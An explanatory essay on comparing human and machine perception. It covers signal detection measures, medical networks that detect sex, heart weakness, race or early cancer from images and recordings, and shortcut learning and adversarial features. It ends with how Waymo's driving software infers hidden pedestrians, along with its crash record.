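Low efficiency on a test doesn't always mean that an observer lacks the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know that unsupported things should fall, but they are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys.

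To compare people with machines, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or, where neither is possible, choosing a suitable version of the task for each. Even the same photograph may provide different input to each, because people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a program may receive every part of the picture at equal resolution. Some alterations that fool image-recognition programs are too small for an ordinary display to reproduce, so people looking at one cannot see them.

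Machines can underperform for superficial reasons too. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that slightly rewording a question strongly affected some models' answers about what was in an image, while other models' answers remained stable.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) provides a checklist for such experiments. Researchers should isolate the property they want to compare, align the test conditions, and distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient. They should also test whether a result holds in other settings and guard against interpreting machines in human terms.

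A case study by Funke and colleagues shows how much the test conditions can matter. An earlier team had cropped or blurred photographs until people could only just recognise the object. With any further reduction, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the drop for machine vision programs was 0.14. The earlier team concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked. But they had used people's answers to decide when to stop reducing the images. When Funke and colleagues used a network's answers instead, the network's own drop was 0.99.

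A more sensitive test can also reveal abilities that people seemed to lack. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied audio commands that speech-recognition software understands but that people hear as noise. Nobody in earlier research had been able to transcribe them. They set easier tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. In five experiments, people identified which clips contained speech, chose the next word of a familiar phrase, and solved spoken sums, with average scores between 62% and 71%. In the second experiment, they correctly identified 63.0% of the speech clips and 61.5% of the same clips played backwards, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. People could therefore detect some of the speech, although the software still had a large advantage.

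### Testing a superhuman claim

Dolgov was baffled when he first looked at the log of the bus incident, but this was a hard test because he had to work out what the data showed rather than choose between two answers. A fairer test would give people pairs of recordings, one with a pedestrian behind a bus and one without, and ask which contained the pedestrian. They would need the same input as the software, including the lidar returns recorded from the car's low viewpoint as well as the view through the windscreen.

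People would also need training, since hardly anyone has practised with raw lidar data, though Funke and colleagues note that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to any test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* points out that an algorithm doesn't tire, so long sessions would favour the software.

Tests should vary how much time people have. If people failed in the fraction of a second that a car has to react but succeeded with ten minutes per recording, the software's advantage would be speed. That could save lives in traffic, but it differs from finding a signal that no person can find. If trained people still failed with unlimited time on the same data, and the software succeeded, that would be good evidence that the software can extract information that people cannot.

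Recent models outperform people on some matched images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had tried to identify in an earlier study. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Both were shown the same pictures, so a better sensor probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the people and the models may not have had the same viewing time, and ten people are too few to establish that a model is better than every person.

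Athreya and Malladi also measured whether the models and the people failed on the same silhouettes more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Only four models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's scores, from "human-like" ones, which also share their patterns of error and uncertainty. Claiming that a system is superhuman requires only that it score higher than people, whether or not it shares those patterns.

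Similar errors don't prove similar processing either. Zhang and colleagues found that searches that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates (1 would mean the same order of difficulty). But crowded, varied images might be hard for any observer. People usually took longer to decide that a target was absent, whereas the models, which the team had set to answer without extended reasoning, tended to default to one answer. All three were lightweight models from 2025, so stronger ones may not share this weakness.

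### Efficiency and generality

High efficiency shows that a system uses its data well on a particular task, but not that it can do anything else. For a known signal in the right kind of noise, a fixed list of pixel weights has an efficiency of 1, though nobody would call the list intelligent. People often have lower efficiency on laboratory tasks, partly because, as Yuille and Kersten note, human vision is adapted to natural situations. Stronger evidence of generality would be high efficiency on many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without retraining for each. Zhu and Baldwin's networks did not achieve this even within letter recognition. Networks trained on one kind of distortion did worse on the other kinds than networks trained on those kinds.

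Funke and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they trained a network to tell whether an outline was closed or had a gap. The network was right 99.95% of the time on new images of the same kind, while people scored 88% on the easier task of choosing between two images. When the researchers changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, but people who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 91%.

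## Patterns in medical images and recordings that people cannot read

Medicine has many cases in which people and software start from the same data. A doctor viewing an X-ray usually has a more detailed image than the software does, because engineers often shrink images to a few hundred pixels across before training on them. If the software still detects something that doctors cannot, its advantage comes from extracting more information from the image, not from having a better sensor.

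### Sex, heart function and race

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, found that the same photographs reveal a person's sex. The team, mostly from Google, trained networks on pictures from 284,335 patients of a British research project and an American eye-screening service. They reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex both in 12,026 new patients from the British project and in 999 from the American service.

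AUC is short for "area under the curve", but there is an easier way to think about it. Pick one woman and one man at random, and let the network score each photograph for how likely it is to show a woman's eye. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the woman gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory,

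AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7.

The networks also estimated the British patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the group's average age every time. Body mass index was much harder to estimate, with an average error of 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average. For sex, maps of the regions that most influenced the prediction mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the maps don't show which feature there the networks used.

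An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose abnormal rhythms, but to measure how strongly the heart pumps they normally need an ultrasound scan, or echocardiogram. The scan gives the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, paired the two tests for 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients and trained a network to identify ejection fractions of 35% or less from the ECG alone. On 52,870 other patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, identified 86.3% of those with ejection fractions that low, and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest.

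Among patients whose ultrasound showed no such weakness, those the network had flagged, apparently in error, were about four times as likely to develop it later as those it had not. The network may have detected the disease before the ultrasound could, or it may have responded to other conditions that tend to weaken the heart over time.

The hardest result to explain is that neural networks can identify a patient's race from medical scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) treated race as a social category and used patients' self-reports. They trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients. Each network's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from its own collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two. Networks for other kinds of scan only had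 to distinguish Black from White patients. Their AUCs were 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.87 to 0.90 on CT scans from other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team then tried to find the cue the networks were using. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses with 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up. The networks still predicted race with an AUC of about 0.95.

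Filtering the images did not isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps coarse structure, such as the outline of the heart, and blurs fine texture, while a high-pass filter keeps the texture and removes the outlines. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images could predict race even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the predictions were better than chance.

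*Reading Race*, the study's preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), also gives results for X-rays divided into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one square reached an AUC of up to 0.88 with a square from the top row, but 0.60 with the bottom-centre square. Most parts of the image contain some of the cue, whatever it is.

Networks may predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, such as how common each disease is. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75, though balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which can itself hurt performance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar test on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well,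 including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well. The study concluded that the networks had probably inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

The claim that people cannot identify a patient's race from an X-ray also needs a better test. Gichoya and colleagues describe it as a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists. People also seemed unable to understand the distorted audio commands until Lepori and Firestone gave them two answers to choose between. A radiologist who practised on pairs of X-rays, with feedback, might do better than chance, though an AUC of 0.98 would be very hard to match.

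### Cancer before the tumour shows

In April 2026, researchers at the Mayo Clinic and elsewhere published results for REDMOD, a system that looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans on which doctors had found nothing wrong. It measures the texture and structure of the tissue rather than looking for a tumour. According to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026), the training data came from 156 people who were later diagnosed with this cancer and 813 who were not.

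The test used 63 other scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 430 from people without cancer. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63, or 73%, on average about 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists who reviewed the same images caught about 39%. The Straits Times' *AI spots pancreatic cancer years before it shows up* reports that REDMOD caught 68% of the cancers in scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, and radiologists caught 23%.

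REDMOD also wrongly flagged 81 of the 430 healthy people, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Can Spot Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis, Study Finds*. With a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 19%, its d′ is about 1.5. Neither news report gives the radiologists' false alarm rate. If they wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the healthy people, their d′ was at least as high as REDMOD's, and they missed more cancers only because they were more reluctant to flag scans. That seems unlikely for scans taken years before diagnosis, but we can't rule it out from the hit rates alone.

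False alarms matter even more when the disease is rare. Suppose a hospital screened 10,000 high-risk people, of whom 100 were going to develop the cancer. At the same rates, REDMOD would flag 73 of them along with about 1,860 healthy people, so only about one alarm in 27 would be correct. REDMOD performed similarly on two other datasets from different hospitals and scanners. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that its results on repeat scans agreed 90% to 92% of the time.

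The PANDA system is clearer evidence of superhuman extraction, though for cancers already present. It finds them on CT scans taken without the injected dye that normally makes tumours stand out. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, PANDA beat the average radiologist by 34.1% in the share of cancers found and by 6.3% in the share of healthy people cleared. Flagging more scans as cancer would have improved the first figure but worsened the second, so it can't explain the lead. On past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, PANDA correctly cleared 99.9% of those without the cancer. AI's lead was smaller in PANORAMA, a comparison on scans with the dye, where an AI system reached an AUC of 0.92 and a pool of 68 radiologists from 12 countries reached 0.88. The review found no study in which such systems had led to earlier-stage diagnoses or longer survival.

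Sleep laboratories record brain waves, breathing, heartbeat and muscle activity through the night. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* notes that doctors often reduce the whole recording to one index of interrupted breathing. SleepFM, a network described in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026), was trained on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. From one night's recording, it predicts 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75, including 0.85 for dementia and 0.81 for heart attacks. The C-index, which is like the AUC but takes timing into account, is the share of pairs of people in which the one with the higher predicted risk becomes ill first.

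Age alone would account for part of such scores, since older people are more likely to get most of these diseases and sleep changes with age. The figures therefore overstate how much the recording adds to knowing a patient's age. SleepFM also did well when its developers adapted it to a study whose recordings they had left out of the initial training. This is encouraging, though an easier test than running the model unchanged.

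ECG networks have been tested more outside the institutions that developed them. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, report that a device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration was accurate across four American health systems, although incompatible signal formats remain a problem. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes less consistent results elsewhere: one network's performance varied between institutions, and in a European test of another, 96% of negative results were correct but only 39.9% of positive ones were.

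### How a network learns what its teachers cannot see

In all these cases, the right answers came from outside the image or recording, so nobody had to find the pattern to label an example. The researchers took a patient's sex from records, the ejection fraction from an ultrasound, and the presence of early cancer from a diagnosis made a year or more later.

Poplin and colleagues describe the training. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. For each photograph it calculates a prediction, and a program compares this with the label. The size of the error, or loss, is often

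L = −log p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If it gave 90% to "woman" and the patient was a woman, the loss is 0.11. If the patient was a man, it is 2.3. The program then moves every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After many passes through the photographs, the weights pick out whatever combination of pixels best predicts the label. Neither formula refers to eyes or hearts. Replace the column of labels with another one, and the same program will learn to predict that instead.

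This can outdo experts because it uses so many examples. Suppose some feature of the retina, such as the width of a certain vessel, differs between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation. The two groups overlap almost completely, so the feature is useless for judging a single patient by eye. Even to detect the difference, a researcher would need careful measurements of about 800 men and 800 women, enough to make the difference twice as large as its likely random error. With more than 280,000 patients, a difference ten times smaller would be detectable. Weak cues also add up, as faint pixels do for an ideal observer.

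Doctors get little practice of this kind, whereas a network is given the correct answer for every image it trains on. An eye specialist already knows the patient's sex and has no reason to guess it from the retina. A radiologist who calls a pancreas normal may never hear that the patient developed cancer two years later.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) may well contain information that people cannot read. *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* explains that many biological processes leave small traces in the electrical behaviour of heart cells, and that neural networks can combine traces too subtle and entangled for the standard ECG measurements to capture. Networks have used these traces to identify a person's sex, with an AUC of 0.97, and to detect cirrhosis, a liver disease.

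The source of the labels also limits what a network can learn. If the labels are radiologists' opinions, the network can apply those opinions more consistently, and averaging over many radiologists may cancel some individual mistakes, but the network cannot learn to detect disease that all of them missed. Labels from biopsies or later diagnoses remove that limit.

None of this requires an understanding of medicine. The ECG network outputs a number that correlates with a weak heart. It doesn't need to represent blood, muscle or the patient to do this, just as pigeons that psychologists have trained to sort tissue images don't need a theory of cancer. A cardiologist is worse at predicting the ejection fraction from an ECG, but can explain why it matters and what to do about it. So these systems are better than people at extracting some information from medical images and recordings, but this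 is weak evidence of general intelligence.

A network can also learn more than its designers intended. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze its weights, and trained one new final layer to predict race. The resulting model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The features learned for detecting disease therefore already contained information about race, but this does not show that the network used that information when diagnosing disease.

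### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the system is meant to detect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a clear case in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

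The hospitals had very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, many of them taken with portable machines at the bedsides of people too ill to move, and in 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other images. Anyone who simply ranked its X-rays above the NIH's, without looking at a single lung, would get an AUC of

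0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this trick cannot help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The team trained a network to identify where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image, perhaps because of differences in processing or compression.

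To test whether the pneumonia networks used this, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with the same overall rate of pneumonia but with the cases split differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
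| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on familiar data, but its results in Indiana were no better than the balanced version's and usually looked worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue to the disease.

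Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could recognise the disease on chest X-rays. The teams had often taken their positive and negative images from separate collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, showed a similar loss when tested on the first set.

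DeGrave and colleagues then altered the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers in one pair of positive and negative images, the network's estimate of the odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimated odds. The networks had probably learned something about the disease itself, since a second technique for showing how the two groups differed changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers. But the team concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

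More careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in the one that computer scientists assembled but not in the three that medical professionals curated. Better network designs seem to help less. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the design had a limited effect, whereas collecting better data had "a very sizable impact".

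### Useful features that people do not notice

People can at least see a metal token once someone points it out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks also rely on patterns that are real and predictive but incomprehensible to people. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, an altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person, but the network labels it a cat.

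The argument depends on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to indicate the right answer. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.3 either way. The texture is useful because y·f(x) averages 0.1, but it is not robust because an opponent can push that average down to −0.2.

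In the central experiment, the team altered pictures so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the wrong class. A dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked full of wrong labels. The team then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it correctly classified many unaltered photographs. It could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible shapes, so it must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also applied to photographs of real cats.

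The researchers made two versions of the set. In one, they chose the new class at random, so the visible shapes did not help the network predict it. In the other, they always replaced each class with the same wrong one, so the shapes were misleading. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks learned the non-robust features even in the second case. In a separate experiment, networks trained on data with non-robust features removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, which suggests that those features had helped networks classify pictures correctly.

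Critics accepted much of this but disputed how far it goes. Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* likewise separates alterations that add or remove real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's weights. The two explanations are compatible, since a network can be vulnerable to both kinds of alteration.

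*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which people had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did so well above chance for most of the images. People can therefore at least partly perceive some of what misleads networks, though the experiments used particular ways of making such images and the result may not apply to the faint alterations in Ilyas's pictures. The paper also calls for a theory of artefacts, which are patterns that come from how data arises or is recorded rather than from the object of interest. An artefact can still be informative, as the Doppler shift in a siren's pitch is to someone listening for an ambulance.

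Ilyas and colleagues call a feature predictive if it correlates with the label. By that definition, a faint trace of one hospital's image compression can qualify just as much as a faint change in lung tissue. Their experiment shows that patterns people cannot see may be more than random quirks of one network, but it does not show whether any given pattern is related to the disease.

### Discovery or artefact

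Suppose that in the training data, every X-ray of a patient with a certain disease shows both a subtle change in the lungs and a particular metal token. One network learns to detect the lung change and another learns to detect the token. Both have the same training loss and classify new X-rays from the same hospital perfectly, so testing on any number of patients there would not distinguish them. At a second hospital that uses different tokens, the first network still works, but the second does no better than chance.

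Testing a network at another hospital is much better, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network might learn to detect the tube. It would do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis most. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also reliably recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network could gain accuracy from sex alone.

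Researchers can test a visible cue by removing or swapping it and checking whether the prediction changes. If they cannot see the cue, they have to remove information without knowing what matters, as Gichoya and colleagues did. Their networks passed tests on other hospitals' X-rays and kept working after nearly every attempt to remove the cue, so a single hospital's marker is an unlikely explanation. The cue could still be some unknown aspect of the body, a trace of how people's lives differ, or a mixture of many small cues. The retinal result is more likely to reflect anatomy, since the sexes differ biologically and the maps highlighted a specific structure, the optic disc, but the maps do not show what about it differs between the sexes.

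Doctors can test whether a prediction is useful without settling this. In the EAGLE trial, described in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026), researchers randomly assigned groups of primary-care clinicians to work with or without an ECG network's results. Access to the network's results led to more new diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days, particularly among patients the network had flagged. There is no such evidence yet for REDMOD. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes a trial that will follow people at high risk, many of them with newly diagnosed diabetes, and count both false alarms and cancers found.

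## How driving systems infer what they cannot see, and where they fail

A network that reads heart traces can pass its score to a doctor, who decides what to do. A driverless car has to turn a weak signal into steering and braking on its own, usually within a fraction of a second. It also has to allow for people and vehicles that none of its sensors can detect at that moment.

### From a faint return to a steering command

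Waymo has published the outline of its software but few details. Each type of sensor has an encoder, a network that turns raw measurements into numbers describing whatever matters for driving. According to Dolgov's account on Cheeky Pint, all the encoders feed one joint representation, instead of the car building separate versions of the scene from the cameras and lidar and then comparing them. Two hints that are each too weak alone can therefore add up. The sensors can also correct one another. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera picks up a stop sign, and lidar helps to show that it is only a reflection in a shopfront or a picture on the back of a bus.

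The software also keeps explicit records of things engineers already know are important, such as objects, roads, signs and speed limits. Dolgov calls these records intermediate representations. A record for the pedestrian behind the bus might give a position, a direction and a walking speed. Engineers can read such a record, unlike an encoder's output, which is a set of unlabeled numbers.

A decoder then predicts several things each road user might do next and chooses a path that suits the likely ones. Waymo trains the encoders and decoder together, using the same method that trains a medical network, so an error in the final path can change the encoders' weights as well as the decoder's. If keeping a faint reflection leads to better driving, the lidar encoder can learn to keep it.

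Before the car moves, a separate program checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this validation layer a "hard backstop" but doesn't say whether the layer has its own way of finding objects. If it relies on the same records as the decoder, it would also miss any pedestrian absent from those records.

Some of the records describe things that are out of sight. Waymo's 2021 example is a car that overtakes a slow truck on a freeway and disappears behind it. The software keeps a record that the car may still be there, and takes this into account before changing lanes. A standard way to estimate the hidden car's position is to assume it continues at its last known speed and let the uncertainty grow. If the car was doing 30 metres per second, give or take 1, after three seconds it should be 90 metres further on, give or take 3. The software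 also treats space that its sensors cannot reach, such as the far side of a blind bend, as unknown instead of empty, and slows down.

### Teachers and students

According to Dolgov, Waymo's training starts with a large foundation model that learns how the physical world works and how people behave in traffic. Engineers specialise this model into three others: a driver, a simulator that generates realistic traffic, and a critic that picks out interesting events and grades the driving. All three are still too big to run in a car. Each then acts as a teacher for a smaller, faster "student" network, which learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs in a step called distillation. The driver's student becomes the core of the software in the car, while the simulator stays in the cloud.

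Waymo needs a simulator and a critic because copying human drivers isn't enough. A network trained only on good driving has few examples of how to recover from its own small mistakes. If it drifts towards the kerb, it soon encounters a view that was rare in its training data. Replaying recorded traffic doesn't solve this, because the recorded cars don't react to the software. Waymo's simulator makes other traffic react, so the software can try actions and learn from the results. The critic's grade serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, a method that makes well-graded actions more likely. The explicit records keep the computation manageable, since the simulator can often move objects around a map without generating every pixel and laser return.

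Waymo says that without a good critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But according to Dolgov, the driver, the simulator and the critic are all derived from the same foundation model. If that model underestimated a hazard, the simulator might rarely generate it and the critic might not penalise the driver for ignoring it. The mistake would then become apparent only on real roads.

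### Weighing a faint signal

Bayes' rule shows how much a weak lidar return should change the software's estimate that someone is behind the bus. It is simplest to write with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(pattern | pedestrian) / P(pattern | no pedestrian).

The vertical bar means "given". The following numbers are invented, because Waymo has published none for the incident. Suppose there is a pedestrian behind 2% of the buses that stop this way. The faint pattern appears in 60% of lidar frames when a pedestrian is there and in 3% when nobody is, perhaps because of a puddle or a drifting bag. The pattern is therefore 20 times as likely with a pedestrian as without one.

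Before the first frame, the odds of a hidden pedestrian are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. One frame with the pattern multiplies the odds by 20, to 0.408, which is a probability of 0.408/1.408 = 0.29. A second, independent frame with the pattern multiplies them by 20 again, to 8.16, and the probability rises to 0.89. On a road where hidden pedestrians are ten times rarer, the same two frames raise the probability to only 0.44.

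| Evidence | Probability if 2% of such buses hide a pedestrian | Probability if 0.2% do |
|---|---|---|
| No lidar frame yet | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| One frame with the pattern | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Two independent frames with it | 0.89 | 0.44 |

These inferences therefore depend heavily on context. Two cars with identical lidars and identical returns should reach different conclusions about what is hidden if one is at a busy city crossing and the other is beside a broken-down bus on an empty road.

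The result also depends on the assumption that the frames are independent. A puddle that produces a false pattern in one frame will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after a first appearance, the pattern recurs 80% of the time with a pedestrian and 50% of the time without one. The second frame then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.29 to 0.40 instead of the 0.89 calculated for independent frames. Movement helps distinguish pedestrians from puddles, because walking feet, like those the lidar detected under the bus, change position from frame to frame in a way that puddles don't.

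The car can react before it confirms that a pedestrian is there. Suppose slowing slightly does 1 unit of harm, braking hard does 50 because another car may hit it from behind, and hitting a pedestrian does 200. If either action would prevent the collision, slowing is worthwhile when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%, and braking hard when it exceeds 25%. With these values, the car should slow slightly before it has any lidar evidence. In the real incident, the car slowed and swung a little wider, a small precaution that makes sense when a pedestrian is possible but not certain.

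Training can teach the network the right probabilities without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose 29 out of 100 similar training situations involved a pedestrian. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what actually happened, and its average is lowest when the network outputs 0.29 for a pedestrian, so training pushes the output towards that number. This works only if the training examples resemble what the car meets on the road. If engineers fill the training set with interesting cases, such as hidden pedestrians, and don't correct for it, the network will overestimate the probability of a hidden pedestrian.

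### Did explicit objects make the difference?

Collison suggested that the bus incident shows the value of intermediate representations, since a person behind a bus doesn't appear in the camera's pixels. Dolgov agreed that they had improved every part of the model. He said that doing the same with "a black box, purely open loop imitative system" would be "very, very difficult", though not impossible.

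Collison's argument is weaker than it sounds. The lidar returns from the feet enter the system whether or not it keeps a list of objects, and a network without such a list could form an equivalent internally. Dolgov's comparison also changes three things at once: the rival system has no explicit objects, never trains in a simulator that reacts, and learns only by imitation.

Imitation alone might explain the difficulty. A human driver in the same position could not have known about the pedestrian and would not have slowed down. A network trained to copy such drivers is not rewarded for using a faint return from under a bus, and might even learn to ignore it. Training the network to predict where pedestrians are does reward using that return. The recording can supply the correct answer, because the pedestrian walks into view a second or two later. That later part of the recording serves as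 the label, as the later diagnosis did for the pancreatic scans.

Waymo could separate these explanations by training four networks of the same size on the same sensor data. Two would represent objects explicitly and two would not. In each pair, one network would learn only by imitation and the other would also practise in a simulator. Waymo could then test all four on recordings in which a pedestrian later emerged from behind a vehicle, mixed with similar recordings in which nobody did, and compare hit rates, false alarm rates and how early each network slowed the car. If the networks without explicit objects did just as well after simulator practice, explicit objects would be convenient for engineers but unnecessary for the detection. Researchers could also freeze a network without explicit objects and train a single extra layer to read out the hidden pedestrian, as Banerjee and colleagues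 did with race. Success would show that the network had learned to represent the pedestrian without being explicitly trained to do so.

Waymo has tried something close to the black box in a research system called EMMA (End-to-End Multimodal Model for Autonomous Driving). Dolgov said Waymo took an existing vision-language model, which receives images and produces text, and fine-tuned it to produce a path for the car instead. He finds it astonishing that the result drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions. He thinks it works because driving resembles conversation, in that each participant's move affects the others, and history and context matter.

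He also judged this approach to be "orders of magnitude away" from what a car without a human driver needs, though it might be good enough for a system that assists a driver. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles might seem flawless to a passenger for months, but a fleet covering four million miles a week would make 400 such mistakes a week. EMMA is some evidence that general knowledge carries over to driving, but Dolgov attributes the reliability of Waymo's cars to the specialised work on top of it.

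### The crash record

Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, accounting for chance alone. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

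The reduction varies a great deal with the type of crash. The table covers crashes in which someone reported an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

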